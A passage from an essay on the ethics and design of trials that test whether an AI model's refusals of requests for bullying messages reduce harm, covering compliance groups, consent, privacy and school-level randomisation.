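A company shouldn't run a trial with a compliance group, even though it would answer the most basic question, whether refusing reduces harm at all. In the invented example, complying with 10,000 requests instead of refusing them leads to 1,200 more humiliating messages, which go to people who haven't agreed to take part. Compliance might add no harm if displacement were complete, but researchers can't assume that before running the trial.

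Randomising only among answers that withhold the text avoids the problem, though it can't show what refusing itself achieves. There are safer ways to study that question:

- Researchers can use chance differences in what a model refuses, as Kireyev did.
- A company that is about to introduce stricter refusals can choose at random who gets them first. It would then supply no harmful text that it wasn't already supplying, although a long delay would be hard to justify if it expected the new refusals to be safer.
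- Adult volunteers can play a game in which another player treats them unfairly, and then ask an assistant for help with an insulting message. If the other player is an actor who has agreed to receive insults, even a compliance group may be acceptable. But people will probably be less angry with a stranger in a game than with a classmate.

Consent is difficult because telling a teenager that researchers are studying bullying could change what the teenager does. One compromise is to ask users well in advance for permission to test different wordings, explain the study afterwards and let them withdraw their data. An ethics committee independent of the company should decide whether this is enough. The trial is easier to defend if the company could reasonably give any of the tested answers to anybody. Still, people who agree to take part may be less hostile than those who don't.

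The logs would also contain the names and secrets of classmates who never used the assistant. Researchers could reduce this risk by keeping only coded outcomes, such as "reworded the request", and deleting the text. Follow-up questions could also expose users, because a notification asking whether someone sent a cruel message could appear on a tablet that the whole family uses. For systems that tailor replies to a person's history, Cima and colleagues recommend human review, limits on profiling and a way to opt out, and the same protections would make sense here.

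To study teenagers, researchers would normally need permission from both the teenager and a parent. Asking the parent after a harassing request would reveal what the teenager had written, so researchers would have to ask earlier, such as when the parent sets up the account. The trial would also need staff who can respond if someone is in danger, and an independent board with the power to withdraw an answer that seems to increase bullying. Starting with adults who want to humiliate a colleague or a former partner would be safer, though the results might not apply to teenagers.

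Researchers could measure the effect on targets without identifying them by randomly assigning whole schools to different versions of an assistant, then giving all pupils an anonymous questionnaire about being bullied. This would include bullying with messages that pupils wrote themselves or got from another assistant. The trial would have to be large because pupils at the same school tend to have similar experiences, so each additional pupil provides less new information. With 100 pupils per school and a modest correlation of 0.02 between them, the trial would need about three times as many pupils as one that randomized pupils individually. To detect a fall from 10% to 9% in the share who are bullied, it would need roughly 400 schools in each group, compared with 39 in the first KiVa trial. Most bullying doesn't involve an assistant, so changing the assistant's answers might have an even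 smaller effect.
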